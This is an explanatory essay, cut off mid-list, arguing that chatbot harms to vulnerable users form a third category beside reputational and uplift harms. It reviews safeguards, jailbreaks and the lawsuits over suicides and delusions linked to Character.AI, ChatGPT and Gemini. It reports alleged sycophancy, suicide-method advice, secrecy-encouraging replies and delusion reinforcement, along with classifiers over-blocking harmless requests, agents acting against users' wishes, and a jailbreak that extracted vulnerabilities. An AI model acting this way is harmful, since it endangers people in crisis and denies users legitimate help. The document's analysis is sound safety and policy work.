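# Chatbot harms to vulnerable users as a third category beside reputational and uplift harms

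## Reputational harm, uplift harm and the argument that rests on dividing them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are programs that converse with people in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI in some form.

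People who work on AI safety commonly divide chatbot harms into reputational harms, where an output embarrasses the company but injures hardly anyone, and uplift harms, where an output helps malicious people who could injure a great many. Some argue from this division that companies will deal with reputational harms themselves, so everyone else should put their money and effort into preventing uplift harms. The division has become harder to maintain because of harm to users who are young, ill, in crisis or isolated, above all the suicides over which families have sued chatbot companies.

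### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm. Developers of the leading chatbots use several at once because each of them sometimes fails. The most basic is training. After a model has learned from text, people rate its answers, and further training pushes it toward the answers they prefer, including refusals to help with crimes. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

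Companies place classifiers around the trained model, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and interrupt when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, reasoning that a wide "safety margin" lets fewer harmful ones through. As a result, the classifiers also block some programmers' ordinary debugging questions. A weaker model answers the blocked requests.

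In monitoring, the company looks through past use for patterns of misuse and can close accounts. Product limits restrict who may use what, and for how long. Examples include age checks and Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners.

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped. Some jailbreaks unlock one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. It also reports that, of two models released six months apart, one took expert testers about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for biological misuse as the other.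 So it makes sense to think of safeguards as making misuse harder. How much harder varies a great deal by company and by type of request, so it matters what determines where companies direct their work on safeguards.

### Reputational harm and uplift harm

Reputational harm is damage to a company's standing from an output that offends or embarrasses but injures few people or none. In November 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept ranking Musk at the top when users asked it for comparisons. According to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James*, it also rated him smarter than Leonardo da Vinci. The Independent quoted an answer that ranked his intelligence "among the top 10 minds in history". The posts soon disappeared. Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a security and trust program at Cornell Tech, called them a "mostly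 amusing" reminder that no AI tool is unbiased. The episode injured no one, but newspapers in Ireland, Britain and the United States covered it.

Other embarrassments are harder to classify. In May of the same year, Grok falsely insisted that there was a "white genocide" in South Africa, an error the company blamed on an unauthorized modification. Such false claims may well do harm, but it would be spread thinly over many readers and nearly impossible to trace in any one of them. The definition covers cases where the injury is small, and people can reasonably disagree about which cases those are.

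Uplift harm is the harm a malicious person does after a model has made them more capable. "Uplift" is the difference between what the person can do with the model and what they could have done with a search engine, a library and the other models on the market. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of someone developing a biological weapon. The company's own assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give such a person capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

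This harm is hard to guard against because the same knowledge is used in medicine. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier cannot easily tell that kind of research from similar work with malicious aims, so when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic narrowed the block in August, which cut diverted biology questions by about 85 percent in its testing.

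Uplift is what a model adds to what an attacker could already do, so an alarming output may provide very little of it. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and obtained a number of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model for everyone for more than two weeks. It then gave weaker models the same task and reported that they found the same vulnerabilities. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but comparing the model with weaker ones is the correct way to test for uplift.

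### Press salience and expected harm

The division rests on two separate scales. One is press salience, which is how readily a harm becomes a news story that reporters trace to a named company. A harm scores high if it has a definite date, evidence that can be shown, such as a screenshot, and an obvious culprit. Grok's flattery of Musk had all three.

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. If outcome *i* has probability $p_i$ and does damage $h_i$, the expected harm is

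$$\sum_i p_i h_i$$

Suppose a chatbot is certain to insult a celebrity this year, but the insult injures nobody, so the expected number of deaths from it is zero. Suppose the chatbot also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance this year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths from the attack is ten, even though it almost certainly won't happen and newspapers will have nothing to report.

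Real estimates are much less precise than this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, which gathers and refines judgments over several rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the probability of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 10 percent or more if companies and governments carry on as usual. Multiplying these probabilities by the study's threshold of a million deaths would not give expected deaths, because an outcome also counted as catastrophic if it cost more than 100 billion dollars or did intangible harm on an equivalent scale. The estimates are also judgments about events with few precedents. Still, they show that informed people attribute a good deal of expected harm to outcomes that have not happened yet.

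The definitions of press salience and expected harm are independent, so a harm can score high on both scales, low on both, or high on only one. The two-way split is the claim that chatbot harms that score high on one scale score low on the other, so that some make headlines but do little damage, while others could do great damage but make few headlines. This is an empirical claim, which the definitions alone cannot establish.

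### The argument

With those terms in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. Companies guard against what makes headlines.
2. What makes headlines does little damage.
3. The gravest misuse makes few headlines before it happens.
4. So commercial pressure leaves the gravest harms under-protected, and outside effort should go there.

"Outside effort" means the money and labor of people who do not answer to a chatbot company's balance sheet: governments, foundations, universities, independent researchers.

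The history of chatbots as products gives premise 1 good initial support. In their 2023 essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar point out that the older model GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but its tendency to repeat offensive stereotypes kept it from the general public. Meta released its Galactica model shortly before ChatGPT appeared and pulled it within days because it produced biased nonsense. RLHF largely fixed the problem without needing foundation funding, and OpenAI got a multi-billion-dollar business out of the fix.

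The same essay draws an early distinction similar to the two-way split, but it divides harms by intention and does not consider bad press. It argues that training protects everyday users from accidental harm but does very little against an adversary with even a small budget, who can pay someone to remove the training from a model. It leaves aside filters such as classifiers, which companies have since come to rely on heavily. The point about training still matters here, because step 4 of the argument assumes that work to prevent embarrassment does not also stop serious attackers.

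Chalkidis and Søgaard offer more general reasons for where safety effort goes. Users want to feel comfortable, so companies block hateful and explicit content. Regulation already covers much of that content. Toxic text is also easy to recognize, so a team working on it can show progress. They say this list rests heavily on their own perception, so it is only limited evidence.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, puts the commercial incentive into an economic model. A supplier sells access to a language model to several competing firms, and each firm's cost per unit of output is

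$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety-training data, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost from imperfect safety training, and β determines how fast accidents fall as data grows. Each addition of data helps, but less than the one before, so a firm stops adding data when the next batch would cost more than it saves.

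The equation includes only accidents that lead to reputational losses or regulatory penalties. Other accidents add nothing to *b*, so a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to prevent them. Even for the accidents that are included, Tsoy finds that the supplier may invest too little in safety, because the fees it collects are less than the full benefit of that work. Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, so it does not support extending this reasoning to biological weapons.

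Premise 3 draws on an older idea about markets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". Someone planning an attack keeps quiet about it, and if a filter defeats the plan, the public sees nothing. A successful attack would be an enormous story, and a far-sighted company would fear that publicity in advance. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, while the damage to everyone else can exceed that amount, so this fear would still produce less protection than the public would want.

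People who make this argument tend not to defend premise 2, perhaps because cases like Grok's make it look obvious. Premises 1 and 3 could almost establish the conclusion without it. Premise 2 adds the reassurance that, if headline harms are small, outsiders lose little by following the advice and leaving them to the companies, even where the companies handle them badly.

The argument is usually made only in part. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) comes close to its conclusion. It advises governments, international organizations and foundations to support the technical work that most reduces large-scale risk relative to how much it adds to a product's usefulness. Developers already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so public money spent on that may only replace what they would have spent themselves. The paper also describes a "dangerous valley",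 in which a system becomes safe enough for its maker to release profitably but remains too dangerous for its release to be good for society. The paper's argument is about usefulness, and bad press plays little part in it, but it has the same structure as the argument discussed here.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the effect of attention within a single company. Its channel for reporting jailbreaks is more open for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, apparently because of outside pressure and not because cyberattacks are worse.

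Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) makes a related but stronger argument. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to allow an AI into use until its legible problems are solved, so solving them brings the release date forward and leaves less time for problems the leaders cannot see. On this view, work on legible problems may do harm, whereas under the argument from headlines it is only a poor use of outsiders' time.

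Several readers of Dai's essay doubted that leaders hold back deployment. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok caused a scandal with Nazi-themed posts. Dai also reports alignment researcher Paul Christiano's objection that progress on a hidden problem sometimes requires solving a visible one first. This objection also applies to the argument from headlines, because if a team learns to build good classifiers by filtering insults, some of what it learns will help it filter requests about pathogens.

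The value of a piece of safety work is the harm that would occur without it minus the harm that occurs with it. The argument appeals to people choosing what to fund or where to work because it gives them a simple way to estimate this difference. If a foundation pays for a filter against offensive jokes that the company would have built three months later, the only benefit is fewer offensive jokes for those three months. The foundation also frees part of the company's budget for something else, possibly for building a more powerful model sooner. If the foundation pays instead for protection that no company would have built, it gets credit for the whole effect. Given premises 1 to 3, a funder could do much of this estimate by checking which harms newspapers cover, and then work on the others.

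When a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, the story has a date and a named company, and newspapers report it. No such death has a single cause, and claims in lawsuits about the chatbot's role are allegations. The AI Security Institute, writing about people who turn to chatbots for companionship, mentions "high-profile instances of harm" alongside many good experiences. Judged by press attention, the death belongs with Grok's praise of Musk, but someone has died, so Premise 2 is false in this case. A funder who still followed the argument would leave such deaths to the companies, on the ground that harms reported in newspapers are small.

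## The deaths and lawsuits linked to chatbots

In October 2024, families began suing chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. Since then, adults have sued over delusions they say a chatbot reinforced, and ten US states have sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Nearly everything in these cases is still allegation. Judges have decided whether some of the suits may go ahead and which courts should hear them. As of early December 2026, no court has decided, in any reported ruling, whether a chatbot company is liable for a user's death.

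When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit at the start, the judge assumes that the allegations in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A family can therefore win at this stage without having proved anything about the conversations or the death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had started using Character.AI, a companion app (a chatbot product built to act as a friend, partner or character), less than a year earlier. He talked to a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the app's maker, Character Technologies, in 2021.

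His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that Sewell had become emotionally dependent on the character, the newspaper Dawn reports. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, she also alleged that the character had encouraged him to take his own life. Some of his conversations with the character were sexual.

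Accounts of the case differ on whether the boy's mental health problems began before he used the app. JURIST describes him as already struggling with his mental health when the chatbot allegedly encouraged him. The law firm Winston & Strawn says Garcia claimed that using the app caused a significant decline in his mental health. The company could point to an earlier illness as a separate cause, but an illness brought on by the app would be part of the harm. Both accounts could be partly true, and the case ended before a court heard evidence on the question.

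Garcia claimed strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can show that the maker was careless. She also claimed negligence, which requires proof of carelessness. Character Technologies moved to dismiss the suit on January 24, 2025, according to her testimony to the US Senate (Garcia, 2025).

Slides from George Mason University (2026) reproduce the company's main arguments. Courts had dismissed earlier suits over music, films, television and video games, and the company wanted the same First Amendment protection for free speech to cover its chatbot. It also argued that product liability law does not apply to services or ideas, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty the company owed.

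Judge Anne Conway denied most of the motion on May 21, 2025. Courthouse News quotes her as "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She added the qualifier "at this stage", according to an account carried by Middle Tennessee State University, so she could still decide otherwise later. She also found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' words, and that the company could invoke this right on their behalf. She let claims over Google's alleged role in developing the app go ahead. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Legal Newsline reports.

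Conway let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check could therefore be a defect. This distinction is harder to apply to a complaint that the company designed its characters to express affection.

FIRE, a group that litigates speech cases, complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge's ruling gave the constitutional question "only a cursory analysis". The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found it odd that the defendants could rely on listeners' rights when they were not the listeners and did not clearly claim to be the publishers. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, made the opposing argument to MLex, a legal news service, that chatbots produce words without the expressive intent people have when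 they write a book or song. But if users have a right to receive those words, the protection may not depend on whether anyone intended them, and Conway's order did not resolve this tension.

In a filing of January 7, 2026, the parties in Garcia's case reported a "mediated settlement in principle" that covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported for CNN. In one of the families' cases, a chatbot had allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The parties did not disclose the terms, and according to Fortune (2026), the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

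The settlement came before the evidence-gathering stage, when MLex had expected the plaintiffs to question executives at Character.AI and Google about what they knew of the risks and when. The public still doesn't have those answers.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes the conversations at length, using passages their lawyers selected.

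Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish homework. By late fall he was writing to it about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after his dog and his grandmother died. In December he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming. The Raines allege that from January ChatGPT gave him information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources added. They also allege that it discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning and offered to help him write a note. By March, according to the complaint, he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on the service.

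The Raines' legal theory begins with the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam was using. A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous. The complaint lists several features that, the Raines say, encouraged attachment:

- memory, on by default, that stored personal details and used them in later answers
- human-like expressions of empathy
- sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests
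- replies that invited him to keep talking
- availability at any hour.

None of these features is dangerous in itself, and a student might welcome most of them, but the Raines argue that together they replaced the people around their son. They quote a reply in which ChatGPT compared itself favorably with Adam's brother, who, it said, had "only met the version of you you let him see". The Raines also blame contradictory instructions in OpenAI's rulebook for its models. It required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and, the Raines say, forbade it to ask users what they meant.

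A separate claim, failure to warn, makes a company liable for not telling customers about a danger it knew or should have known about. The Raines say that OpenAI's executives knew these features would endanger minors and released the model anyway. They also say that Altman moved the launch to May 13, 2024, a day ahead of a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The complaint cites press reports and former employees for the shortened testing, so a court would need documents or testimony from inside the company to establish it.

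According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system, a set of classifiers that scores messages for signs of self-harm, flagged 377 of the messages, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The rate rose from two or three flagged messages a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that Adam was 16. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation, although the company blocked requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

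If those figures are right, OpenAI had the information and did not act on it. According to the complaint, the moderation system also missed the danger in the last image Adam sent, scoring it at 0 percent for self-harm risk. Better classifiers might have caught that image, but OpenAI still needed a rule for what to do about the 377 messages the system had already flagged.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answer, in November 2025, called the death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT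 without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm.

The complaint partly supports OpenAI's account of Adam's history, since it quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history makes it harder to show that he would not have died without ChatGPT. But much of what the Raines allege is that the product was unsafe for someone who already had suicidal thoughts, and his history does not refute that claim.

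The "more than 100" figure is also compatible with the Raines' account, since they concede that crisis resources sometimes appeared. A count of referrals doesn't distinguish those followed by the information Adam had asked for from those followed by a refusal, which are very different responses. The terms-of-use argument seems weaker as an account of safety, whatever its force in court, because a contract clause is very unlikely to stop a teenager in crisis.

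### The coordinated suits in California

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. The suits were on behalf of six adults and one teenager, and four of the seven had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

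The lawyers soon asked for one court to handle these seven suits together with the Raines'. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the five people in this group who died: Adam Raine was 16, Amaurie Lacey 17, Zane Shamblin 23, Joshua Enneking 26 and Joseph Ceccanti 48. Safeguards that apply only to minors would not have covered the last three, who were adults. Three living adults, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, brought the other suits.

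Four of the death cases also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The plaintiffs use it to argue "negligence per se", a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can count as evidence of negligence. They will have trouble proving that the aid or encouragement was deliberate, because a language model has no legal intent. They would presumably have to show intent in the company's conduct, and OpenAI will say that it trained the model to discourage suicide.

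Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request on February 3, 2026 (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The twelve suits filed by then became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, or the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of a woman whose son killed her. Coordination lets one judge settle shared legal questions and manage the evidence once, while each family keeps its own case. It also delayed the cases, because Murphy paused every suit, including the Raines', until the courts assigned a judge to the whole group.

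In August 2026 that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant. The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), but that count comes from one local outlet and lawyers are still adding cases. No trial date has been publicly reported.

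One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. Like Raine, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and steered him toward dark existential ideas. When he later wrote about suicide, they say, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father, Charbel Habib, says the exchanges convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The lawyers in the first eight suits said all of them concerned the same version of ChatGPT. The Habib case will test the families' theory on conversations from 2026, after OpenAI had faced the first suits and changed its safeguards.

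Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability and leave the families to prove negligence. The families reply that choices such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety are design decisions, like those a manufacturer makes. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the suits apply traditional product liability theories to a new technology. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for coordination, they acknowledged that there are few appeals court rulings to rely on. Schulman can consider Conway's reasoning in *Garcia*, but a ruling by a federal trial judge in Florida doesn't bind him.

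The policy argument for strict liability is that it gives a company a reason to find and fix dangers that outsiders could never prove it had overlooked. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, objects that it compensates "visible harm" while discouraging systems whose benefits are mostly unseen. For example, a student whom a chatbot helped through a bad night has no reason to go to court. McGinnis's objection is serious if courts make companies pay for every bad outcome, but it has less force against a rule limited to defects, because the plaintiff would still have to show that something was wrong with the design.

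### Delusions, and harm to other people

Besides suicide, the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, in some cases while the user's mental health was getting worse. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a California man with bipolar disorder sued in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Because he survived, he can testify about how the conversations affected him, unlike the users in the death cases.

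Google faces a similar suit over its chatbot, Gemini. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, alleged that Gemini had drawn his son into a delusional relationship with it before he died by suicide. Google replied that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. OpenAI's answer to the Raines also relied on the number of referrals. The suit extends the allegations to a third company, beyond the design of GPT-4o or one companion app.

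Some of the people harmed never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions in the preceding weeks. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss that suit because of a separate state suit over the same deaths. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that the state case would not resolve all the claims. He did not rule on who was to blame. In another case, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her stalker's delusions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded that it had suspended the relevant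 accounts and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are closer to uplift harm. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defense that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The claim that it could not have known would be harder to make in a case like the Raines', where the user allegedly wrote openly about his intentions for months.

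### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also announced suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these eight suits in detail. The eight states share the same outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are better read as one set of allegations filed in eight courts than as the results of eight separate investigations.

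The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They say it told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. As evidence, they cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, and a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say it broke. Their examples of harm include encouraging suicide and violence, feeding delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

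A deception claim avoids the hardest part of the families' cases. The Raines need to connect ChatGPT to their son's death, but a state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, even if no court decides what caused any death. The outcome of the states' cases, win or lose, would therefore be little evidence of whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

The complaints also cover issues that aren't specific to vulnerable users, such as poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of such agents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, calling it a "public nuisance" and accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

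The states have recent experience with this approach. Bernard and Hendrix compare the October suits with the states' claims against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, which Meta settled in August. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that earlier, in March, juries in New Mexico and California state courts found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors. Juries will therefore sometimes hold a technology company responsible for what its product does to a child. It is uncertain how far this extends to chatbots, because social media companies mostly carry what other people post, whereas the chatbot suits concern the product's own output.

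### How much the court papers can establish

A complaint contains one side's selection of the evidence. Adam Raine exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and his parents' lawyers quoted the ones that helped their case. OpenAI asks for a "full reading" but has the same incentive to select. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. But a message urging him to call a suicide hotline would probably count as a mention, so the total may include some of the more than 100 referrals that OpenAI cites. Only someone with the whole transcript can tell how many of the mentions were attempts to help.

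The quotations are stronger evidence of how ChatGPT behaved than of what led to Adam's death. If they are authentic, ChatGPT gave those answers to a 16-year-old who had told it he was suicidal. OpenAI could fix that behavior before anyone establishes how much it contributed to his death.

Showing that the chatbot contributed to a death is much harder. It requires judging what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently, or if the person had never used it, when he also had other troubles and other people in his life. A trial could at least bring in medical records, witnesses and the full conversations. The *Garcia* settlement ruled out a trial in the first of these cases, and a settlement is poor evidence either way. A company may settle because it expects to lose or only because it wants to avoid publicity, and an outsider cannot tell which without knowing the terms.

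The families who sue are also not a representative sample of users. They sue because something terrible happened and they found a transcript and a lawyer. The lawsuits leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, which makes chatbots look worse than they are. They also leave out families who never thought to look for conversations, which makes chatbots look better. The Raines learned of the conversations only by searching their son's devices, and the Habibs waited three months for information while the Lebanese authorities examined their relative's devices. Thirty-three lawsuits can't show which omission has the larger effect, and the count will keep rising as more lawyers take such cases, even if the number of deaths does not.

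## Who counts as a vulnerable user and how a chatbot can harm one

Vulnerable-user harm is harm to a chatbot user who is more exposed to it than most users because of age, illness, crisis or isolation. "More exposed" can mean that a given reply is more likely to hurt this person than most people, or that it would hurt this person more severely. Age alone does not identify these users, since those in the lawsuits range from a boy of 14 to a man of 48.

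Vulnerability is defined relative to other users, so it comes in degrees and depends on the kind of reply. Someone recovering from an eating disorder is much more vulnerable than most people to advice about cutting calories, but perhaps no more vulnerable than anyone else to flattery about a business plan.

### Traits, passing states and attachment

Vulnerability can be lasting or temporary. A 13-year-old will be a minor for five more years, and a person with bipolar disorder will probably always have it. But a death in the family, a lost job or a week without sleep can make a person far more vulnerable than they were a month earlier, and no one could tell from their age or medical history.

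A chatbot can also make someone vulnerable who wasn't before. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. An age check or a question about diagnoses when he signed up would not have identified him as vulnerable. He later became isolated, which is one of the conditions in the definition, partly because of his conversations with the chatbot.

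If a chatbot can do this to a healthy accountant, perhaps everyone is vulnerable and the category distinguishes no one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives this objection some support. Participants who received flattering advice about a personal conflict were less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the flattering model more and were more likely to return to it. The paper concludes that anyone can be susceptible. If flattery harms everyone about equally, that harm is still real, but it falls outside the category of vulnerable-user harm.

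For mental health, though, there is evidence that chatbots respond differently to vulnerable users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or a strong fear of abandonment. It held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and a second model scored the replies for concerning behavior. The replies were rated significantly less concerning when the first model instead played a psychologically healthy adult with the same aims. So vulnerable users may get worse replies, as well as suffer more from the same ones. The experiment can't fully separate these two effects, because the scoring model will rate the same encouragement as more worrying when the conversation shows that the user is manic.

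### What the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability covers

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal definition to set beside this one. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, four conditions must hold together:

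- someone puts the system on the market, into service or to use
- the system exploits a vulnerability that comes from one of the three listed sources
- this materially distorts the person's behavior, whether or not anyone intended it to
- the changed behavior causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, but the guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The Commission considers children especially prone to forming attachments to AI. One of its examples is a system that fosters an unhealthy attachment in a child by simulating human emotion. A companion app could therefore break the law through its effect on a 14-year-old, even if its maker meant no harm.

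Adults get less protection. The Commission says loneliness is not a "specific" social situation, because anyone may experience it. Disability means a long-term impairment, so the list does not clearly cover an adult in a short crisis or a recent widower, although it may cover someone who has just lost a job. Exploiting loneliness could still fall under the separate ban in Article 5(1)(a), but that ban requires subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A chatbot that merely agrees too much with a grieving man may well fall outside both bans.

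The Act also doesn't clearly cover someone like Torres. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, argue that it treats vulnerability as a characteristic of the person or as an imbalance of power between people and organizations. They say it misses the vulnerability that arises in any interaction between a person and an AI system, which varies with the system's design. They propose reading "specific social situation" to include such interactions. The Commission's later guidelines make that reading harder to defend, because they interpret the phrase as a legal status or membership of a disadvantaged group. A court could still adopt Galli and Novelli's reading.

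### How agreement strengthens a false or hopeless belief

Chatbots are sycophantic partly because people tend to give good ratings to answers they agree with, and training on those ratings rewards agreement. Most users get some unearned praise as a result. But a user who believes that strangers are following him, or that his life can never improve, may take the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation of that belief.

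Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this could go wrong. A user starts out 50 percent sure of a false statement. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. The surer she is of the false statement, the likelier she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
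3. The chatbot mentions one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and will invent evidence if it has to.
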